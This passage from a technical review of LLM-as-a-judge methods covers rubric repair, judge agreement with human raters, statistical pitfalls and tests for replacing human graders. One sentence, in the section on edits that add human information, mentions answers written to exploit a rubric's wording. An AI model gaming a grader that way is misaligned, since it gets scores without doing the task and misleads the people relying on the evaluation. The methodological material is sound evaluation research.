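| SummEval | τ | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | ρ | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

The control did slightly better than the repaired rubric on all three, though each difference could be due to chance. More of the control clauses had examples (16 of 23, compared with 12 of 23 in the repaired rubric), so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched.

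A vague clause can have several reasonable readings. If the shop's rubric rewards descriptions that "use reviews well", one judge may look for a quotation and another for the points that reviewers liked most. Opus can resolve the disagreement by requiring a quotation, and all five judges will then look for one. But if the shop's graders dislike quotations, the judges will now agree on the wrong reading. Opus could not have learned from the judges' scores which reading the graders preferred.

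The panel is limited because three of its five judges are Claude models, as is the editor, and the other two judges are small models. A more varied panel might disagree about different clauses, but it would still have no information about what the graders meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* therefore recommends using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The shop, for example, could simply ask its graders whether they want quotations.

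### Dropping disputed items instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, get a more encouraging result from the same signal. Instead of rewriting a disputed checklist item, they remove it. For each item, they calculate

(1 + number of outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + total number of outputs)

and keep the item if the result is at least 0.80. If three judges all agree on nine of ten outputs, the item scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays. If they agree on seven, it scores 0.67 and goes.

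On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this raised κ between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The selection used no human labels, so the judges' agreement with each other did give some indication of their agreement with people.

This is compatible with the previous study. *Agreement Without Alignment* scored the same texts for the same qualities before and after the rewrite, while Chen and colleagues changed which items counted, so κ can rise even if no judge gets better at any item. On two sets of financial tasks, the filter kept fewer than half of the items. If the shop's judges disagree about whether a description sounds trustworthy, the filter will remove that item even if it matters most to buyers.

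The signal was also weak where people supplied the labels. On the legal tasks, an item's score under this formula correlated at only 0.127 with its agreement with the human labels. The correlation was above 0.55 on the financial tasks, but another language model supplied those labels. The judges were also still more lenient than people, passing 55.6% to 62.9% of the legal items, while people passed 47.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judges with similar training can make the same errors, which would make a bad item look reliable. Their method can remove items that confuse the judges, but not items that all the judges misread in the same way.

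### Edits that add human information

Some rubric edits do increase judges' agreement with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several edits on school essays and on responses to detailed instructions, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. The table gives Kendall's τ between judge and human scores for some of the results.

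| Task | Edit | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction checklist | One item per call instead of all at once | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 |
| Overall score for following instructions | Three examples added | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 |
| Content of essays | Context and three examples added | 0.610 → 0.676 | 0.680 → 0.694 |
| Word choice in essays | Context and three examples added | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |

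Asking about one checklist item at a time helped most. When the judges answered all the items in one call, they were heavily biased toward "yes". The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement on both essay qualities in the table, but lowered Llama's on word choice. The gains in the second row weren't statistically significant. Splitting an overall score into separate criteria didn't reliably help, partly because the method of combining the criteria may not weigh them as people do.

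The essay examples came with scores from human graders, so they showed the judge where people set the boundaries between levels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the examples came from texts on which the judges already agreed, so they added no information about people's judgments. That difference probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies, although the tasks and judges also differ. *PReMISE* (2026) likewise uses human preferences to find and fix faults in a rubric. It also warns that a rubric can predict people's choices between ordinary answers and still reward answers written to exploit its wording.

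Huynh and colleagues used τ because judges often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale. That is reasonable for comparing rubrics, but it means these gains don't show whether the edits reduced an offset.

Their essay data also suggest that a judge's consistency can be misleading. People had scored the essays with two rubrics, one for overall quality and one for separate criteria. On the argumentative essays, the two sets of human scores had a τ of 0.591, while GPT-4o's two sets had a τ of 0.756 before examples were added to the second rubric. Different people applied the two rubrics, which would lower the human figure. But GPT-4o may also have formed much the same overall impression of each essay with either rubric. Its agreement with the human scores for overall quality was only 0.437.

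## Testing whether a generated metric can replace human raters

Agreement among judges can't show whether a metric is right, so the web shop has to compare its metric's scores with human ratings. Suppose the comparison gives a τ of 0.38. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how the shop calculated it and on how well its graders agree with one another.

### Choices that change the figure

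Correlation measures whether a metric's scores rise and fall with people's, and κ measures whether the scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calculated both for 54 LLM judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier when the study compared their κ with that of human raters. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between LLM judges and experts in 13 studies, and advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

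The treatment of ties can matter even more. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare reports that AI research tools wrote in answer to scientific questions. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. The paper says the lenient rule gives half credit when only one expert calls a tie. That can't be right, because half credit would raise agreement only to 77.5% even if all the other 45% of pairs were such cases.

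It also matters whether the metric has to match one person or the consensus of several, which is less noisy. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their checklists for Japan. Two physicians judged whether an answer met each item, and a further review settled their disagreements. Against the settled labels, nine LLM graders had F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851, while the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898. This comparison favours the physicians, because their own votes helped to settle the labels. The physicians reached only 0.756 with each other, which is lower than any grader's score against the settled labels. A fair figure for the physicians probably lies between 0.756 and their scores against the settled labels.

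### Ranking items and ranking systems

A metric that compares systems well can still compare single outputs badly. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its software on three products. Each cell lists the human score first and the metric's score second.

| Version | Mug | Lamp | Tent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3 | 6, 6 | 3, 9 | 6, 6 |
| B | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 7 | 4, 4 |

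The metric gets every version's average exactly right, so its τ for ranking the versions is 1. The nine descriptions make 36 pairs. The metric correctly orders the nine pairs that share a product and reverses the other 27, so its τ for ranking descriptions is (9 − 27) / 36 = −0.5. The shop could use this metric to choose a version but not to decide which descriptions to publish.

A third option is to calculate τ separately for each product and average the results, which again gives 1. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this for the answers to each query. "τ = 1" alone could refer to any of these calculations, so a paper needs to specify which one it used.

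Metrics usually rank systems more accurately than individual outputs because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose one version's scores are higher than another's by a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. The metric will give the better version a higher score in only about 56% of single comparisons. If it scores 500 descriptions from each version, the better version will have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

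Hwang and colleagues found that their benchmark's scores had a τ-b of 0.40 with human preferences when ranking six systems, but only 0.25 for individual reports. Agreement was also higher when they compared only three systems of clearly different quality, because large differences are easier for both people and judges to see.

Similar rankings can also hide errors that matter to users. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with their adapted checklists and with a plain machine translation of the originals, and the two rankings were similar (τ = 0.817). But when they graded the same answers with both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified items, compared with 7.3% when they regraded unchanged items. One translated item, for a user with chest pain, required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers met that requirement, while 48 met the Japanese version.

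### Estimating the human ceiling

To estimate its human ceiling, the shop needs at least two people to grade the same descriptions without seeing each other's votes. It then has to calculate their agreement using the same coefficient and rule for ties as it does for the metric.

Interpreting a κ of 0.7 between a metric and a human grader requires knowing the κ between two human graders. If half the votes are thumbs-up, a κ of 0.7 means the metric and a grader disagree on 15% of descriptions. Two graders with a κ of 0.75 disagree on 12.5%, so the metric agrees with a grader nearly as often as another person does. If the graders' κ is 0.95, they disagree on only 2.5%, and the metric disagrees with a grader six times as often as another person does.

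A metric can exceed the "ceiling", so the name is slightly misleading. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, a metric that perfectly captured what they have in common would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each person's ratings. This is higher than the correlation between the two people because the metric adds no noise of its own.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders. Agreement on 77.5% sounds high, but 77.0% of all verdicts were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would therefore match a physician about as often as another physician does, without reading anything. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is only about 0.36:

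κ ≈ 1 − 0.225 / (2 × 0.77 × 0.23)

The lazy judge would also do poorly on macro F1, scoring only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, near the top of the physicians' range of 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the model. That is plausible, but an overall score can't show it, because the model could also be making mistakes on cases where all the physicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting those cases separately.

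Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders wouldn't raise this ceiling much, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate real differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own grading.

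Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%. Showing the shop's graders the full product details might therefore help them agree more often. The effect would probably be modest, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

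### Small samples and lucky winners

If a metric is unrelated to the human ratings, τ has a standard error of about 0.13 with 30 untied items, by the formula given earlier. An observed τ of 0.25 is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. The standard error falls to 0.08 with 80 items and 0.04 with 300.

When a study ranks systems, the number of systems matters as well as the number of verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges make 10,000 comparisons each between nine systems. Two judges reached a τ of 0.889 with the human ranking, two reached 0.667 and one reached 0.167. Nine systems make only 36 pairs, so a judge with a τ of 0.667 misorders just four more pairs than a judge with a τ of 0.889. Each judge's τ was also within the range expected if its errors were random.

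Small samples also weaken conclusions about whose judgments to use as the standard. Hwang and colleagues report that their benchmark agreed with experts on 57.3% of 75 comparisons when the experts judged reports on questions they had written themselves, and on 65.0% of 60 comparisons when they judged reports on existing questions in or near their field. The 7.7-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which is at least 8 points.

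The shop can easily estimate the uncertainty in τ with a bootstrap. It draws 80 descriptions at random from its 80, allowing repeats, recalculates τ, and repeats this 2,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If an item has several ratings, the shop should draw whole items, keeping each item's ratings together. Hisada and colleagues resampled whole cases because their 997 labels for testing graders came from 77 conversations.

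None of this corrects for picking the best of several metrics. With 30 descriptions, the best of 20 useless, independent metrics will have a τ of about 0.24 on average, because the highest of 20 random draws is typically 1.87 standard errors above zero. With 48 metrics, the number in Ryan and colleagues' collection, the average rises to about 0.29. A standard p-value for the best metric is misleading because it assumes the shop tested only one.

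Luck can raise even a useful metric's measured agreement with human raters, so the highest-scoring metric needs to be checked on a separate test set. Luck inflates the top score less when the metrics are similar, because they do well or badly on the same examples.

Leaving out awkward results has a similar effect. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* set a threshold of 0.8 for the median τ before collecting its results. The median was 0.667, and would have been 0.778 without the weakest judge. Hwang and colleagues raised their τ-b for systems from 0.40 to 0.70 by leaving out one product, Elicit, whose reports ranked lower with people than on the benchmark. They left it out because reformatting may have harmed its reports, but they noticed this problem only after seeing the disagreement.

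### The alternative annotator test

Even a reliable estimate of agreement doesn't tell the shop whether to stop paying graders. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. It requires at least three people who have rated the same items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how close the judge is to the remaining people, and how close the left-out person is to them. For votes, this is the share of people matched. For scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
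3. Calculate a, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out person, and b, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether a is significantly greater than b − ε, where ε is a margin that allows for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for each person, correct for running several tests, and count the people the judge beats. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

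Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each grade the same 100 descriptions as good or bad, and Ana approves one that Ben, Chloe and the judge all reject. When Ana and the judge are each compared with Ben and Chloe, the judge is closer to them on that description. When Ben and the judge are each compared with Ana and Chloe, they tie because Ana and Chloe disagree.

When three people vote yes or no, the judge beats one of them on a description only when it agrees with the other two and that person doesn't. It loses only when it disagrees with all three, and then it loses to each of them. This happens on eight descriptions here. The margin is 0.1.

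| Left out | Judge closer | Tie | Person closer | b − a | p-value | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 77 | 8 | −0.07 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | 84 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Chloe | 2 | 90 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |

For Ben, a and b are both 0.92. The judge does no better than he does, but the data rule out that it is worse by 0.1 or more. The judge's result against Chloe is also within that margin, but 100 descriptions are too few to rule out a larger shortfall. The judge meets the standard against two of the three people, so it passes the test.

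With a margin of 0.05 it would beat only Ana and fail the test, and with no margin it would beat nobody. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts are more expensive. In their experiments, nearly every judge passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed with one below 0.05. The shop therefore has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one that gives the answer it wants.

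The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except SummEval and MT-Bench. With four examples, two models passed on SummEval. For models that could pass, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, while a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

A poor judge can also pass the test when one label dominates. Experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top score for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because its scores were similarly lopsided, even though their correlation with the experts' scores over the whole dataset was only 0.12. If a shop's graders approve almost everything, a judge that never rejects anything could pass too. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. For a metric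 that only has to rank descriptions, they suggest replacing all the scores with ranks.

Careless graders are easier to beat, so a pass means little unless the shop also reports how well its graders agree with one another.

### When different people rated different items

Crowdworkers often rate a few items and leave, so no three people rate everything. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published in November 2026, remove this requirement. Their AltRA-Test needs three ratings per item, but they can come from anyone:

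1. Draw items at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original dataset.
2. Draw three human ratings for each item, and calculate Krippendorff's α for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one rating per item with the judge's, and calculate α again for the mixed panels.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

In each round, the software calculates

(α for mixed panels − α for human panels) + 0.1 × (1 − α for human panels)

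The judge passes if the fifth percentile of these values is above zero. The last term is the margin, which lets disagreement grow by at most 10%. For example, the mixed panels' α can fall to 0.56 if people reach 0.60, but only to 0.89 if people reach 0.90.

In a mixed panel of three, two of the three pairs of ratings include the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, α for these panels is roughly a third of the human–human agreement plus two-thirds of the judge–human agreement. The judge's agreement with people therefore has to exceed about 0.71 where people agree with each other at 0.75, and 0.94 where they agree at 0.95. A judge at 0.7 would narrowly miss the lower threshold and clearly miss the higher one.

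The same calculation shows why the test is unreliable when people barely agree. Random answers would cut α by two-thirds, but if α is below about 0.13, that loss is smaller than the margin. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random judges started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

In simulations, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111. This figure supports the advice that about 100 items are often enough, but it excludes judges so close to the limit that they would need more than 300.

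The real data covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). With the best prompting method for each combination, the number rose to 95 (47.3%), which is probably too high because the best of up to five methods was chosen and tested on the same items. Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

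One image dataset also had correct labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Most open-ended tasks have no correct labels, so neither test can reveal an error that the judge shares with the graders. For example, if both score confident-sounding answers too highly, the judge will look like a good replacement.

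A judge that passes with the raters as a whole can still disagree with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed with all the raters together, but only one passed in each of the 13 demographic groups.

The web shop can't run either test on its 80 single votes. It would need three votes on each of about 100 descriptions, or 300 in total. For the AltRA-Test, any of its staff could supply them. The votes should be new, since the existing ones helped to build the metric. If the metric gives decimal scores, the shop would also have to set a cut-off for "good" in advance.

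### Checks that need no further ratings

The shop can run some cheaper checks first. Ryan and colleagues use a language model to make outputs deliberately worse, and also to make harmless changes such as rephrasing or reordering. Sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs that score lower than the originals:

sensitivity = (number of items with s_worse < s_original) / N

Stability measures how little the harmless changes affect the score:

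stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s_original − s_same|

Here N is the number of items, and the scores are on a common scale. Suppose three product descriptions score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. After the model removes important details, they score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so sensitivity is 2/3. A tie counts as a miss, which puts judges with only five possible scores at a disadvantage. Harmless rewordings of the original descriptions score 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, so stability is 1 − 0.10/3, or about 0.97.

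Ryan and colleagues ran both checks on simplified sentences, chatbot replies and travel plans. Their metrics detected 81.0% to 97.8% of the degradations, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for random scores. They were also more stable than random scores on all three datasets.

Yet in the main results on test data, the τ between their metrics and human ratings was at most 0.365 on these three datasets. Detecting a deliberately damaged travel plan is much easier than ranking two ordinary ones. A language model also determined what counted as worse, so a metric can pass by matching that model's judgments. If the model damages a description by removing its enthusiastic adjectives, a judge that scores enthusiastic text higher will detect the change, even if the shop's graders prefer the plainer text.

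High stability can also be misleading. If a metric's scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.55, a change of 0.03 after rewording still gives a stability of 0.97 but could reverse much of the ranking. The shop should therefore compare the score changes caused by rewording with the usual score differences between descriptions.

A failed check is easier to interpret. If a metric for completeness gives the same score after a description loses the product's main feature, the shop can fix the metric before asking people for 300 votes. The shop could also ask its graders whether the damaged descriptions are worse, but then the check would need human ratings.
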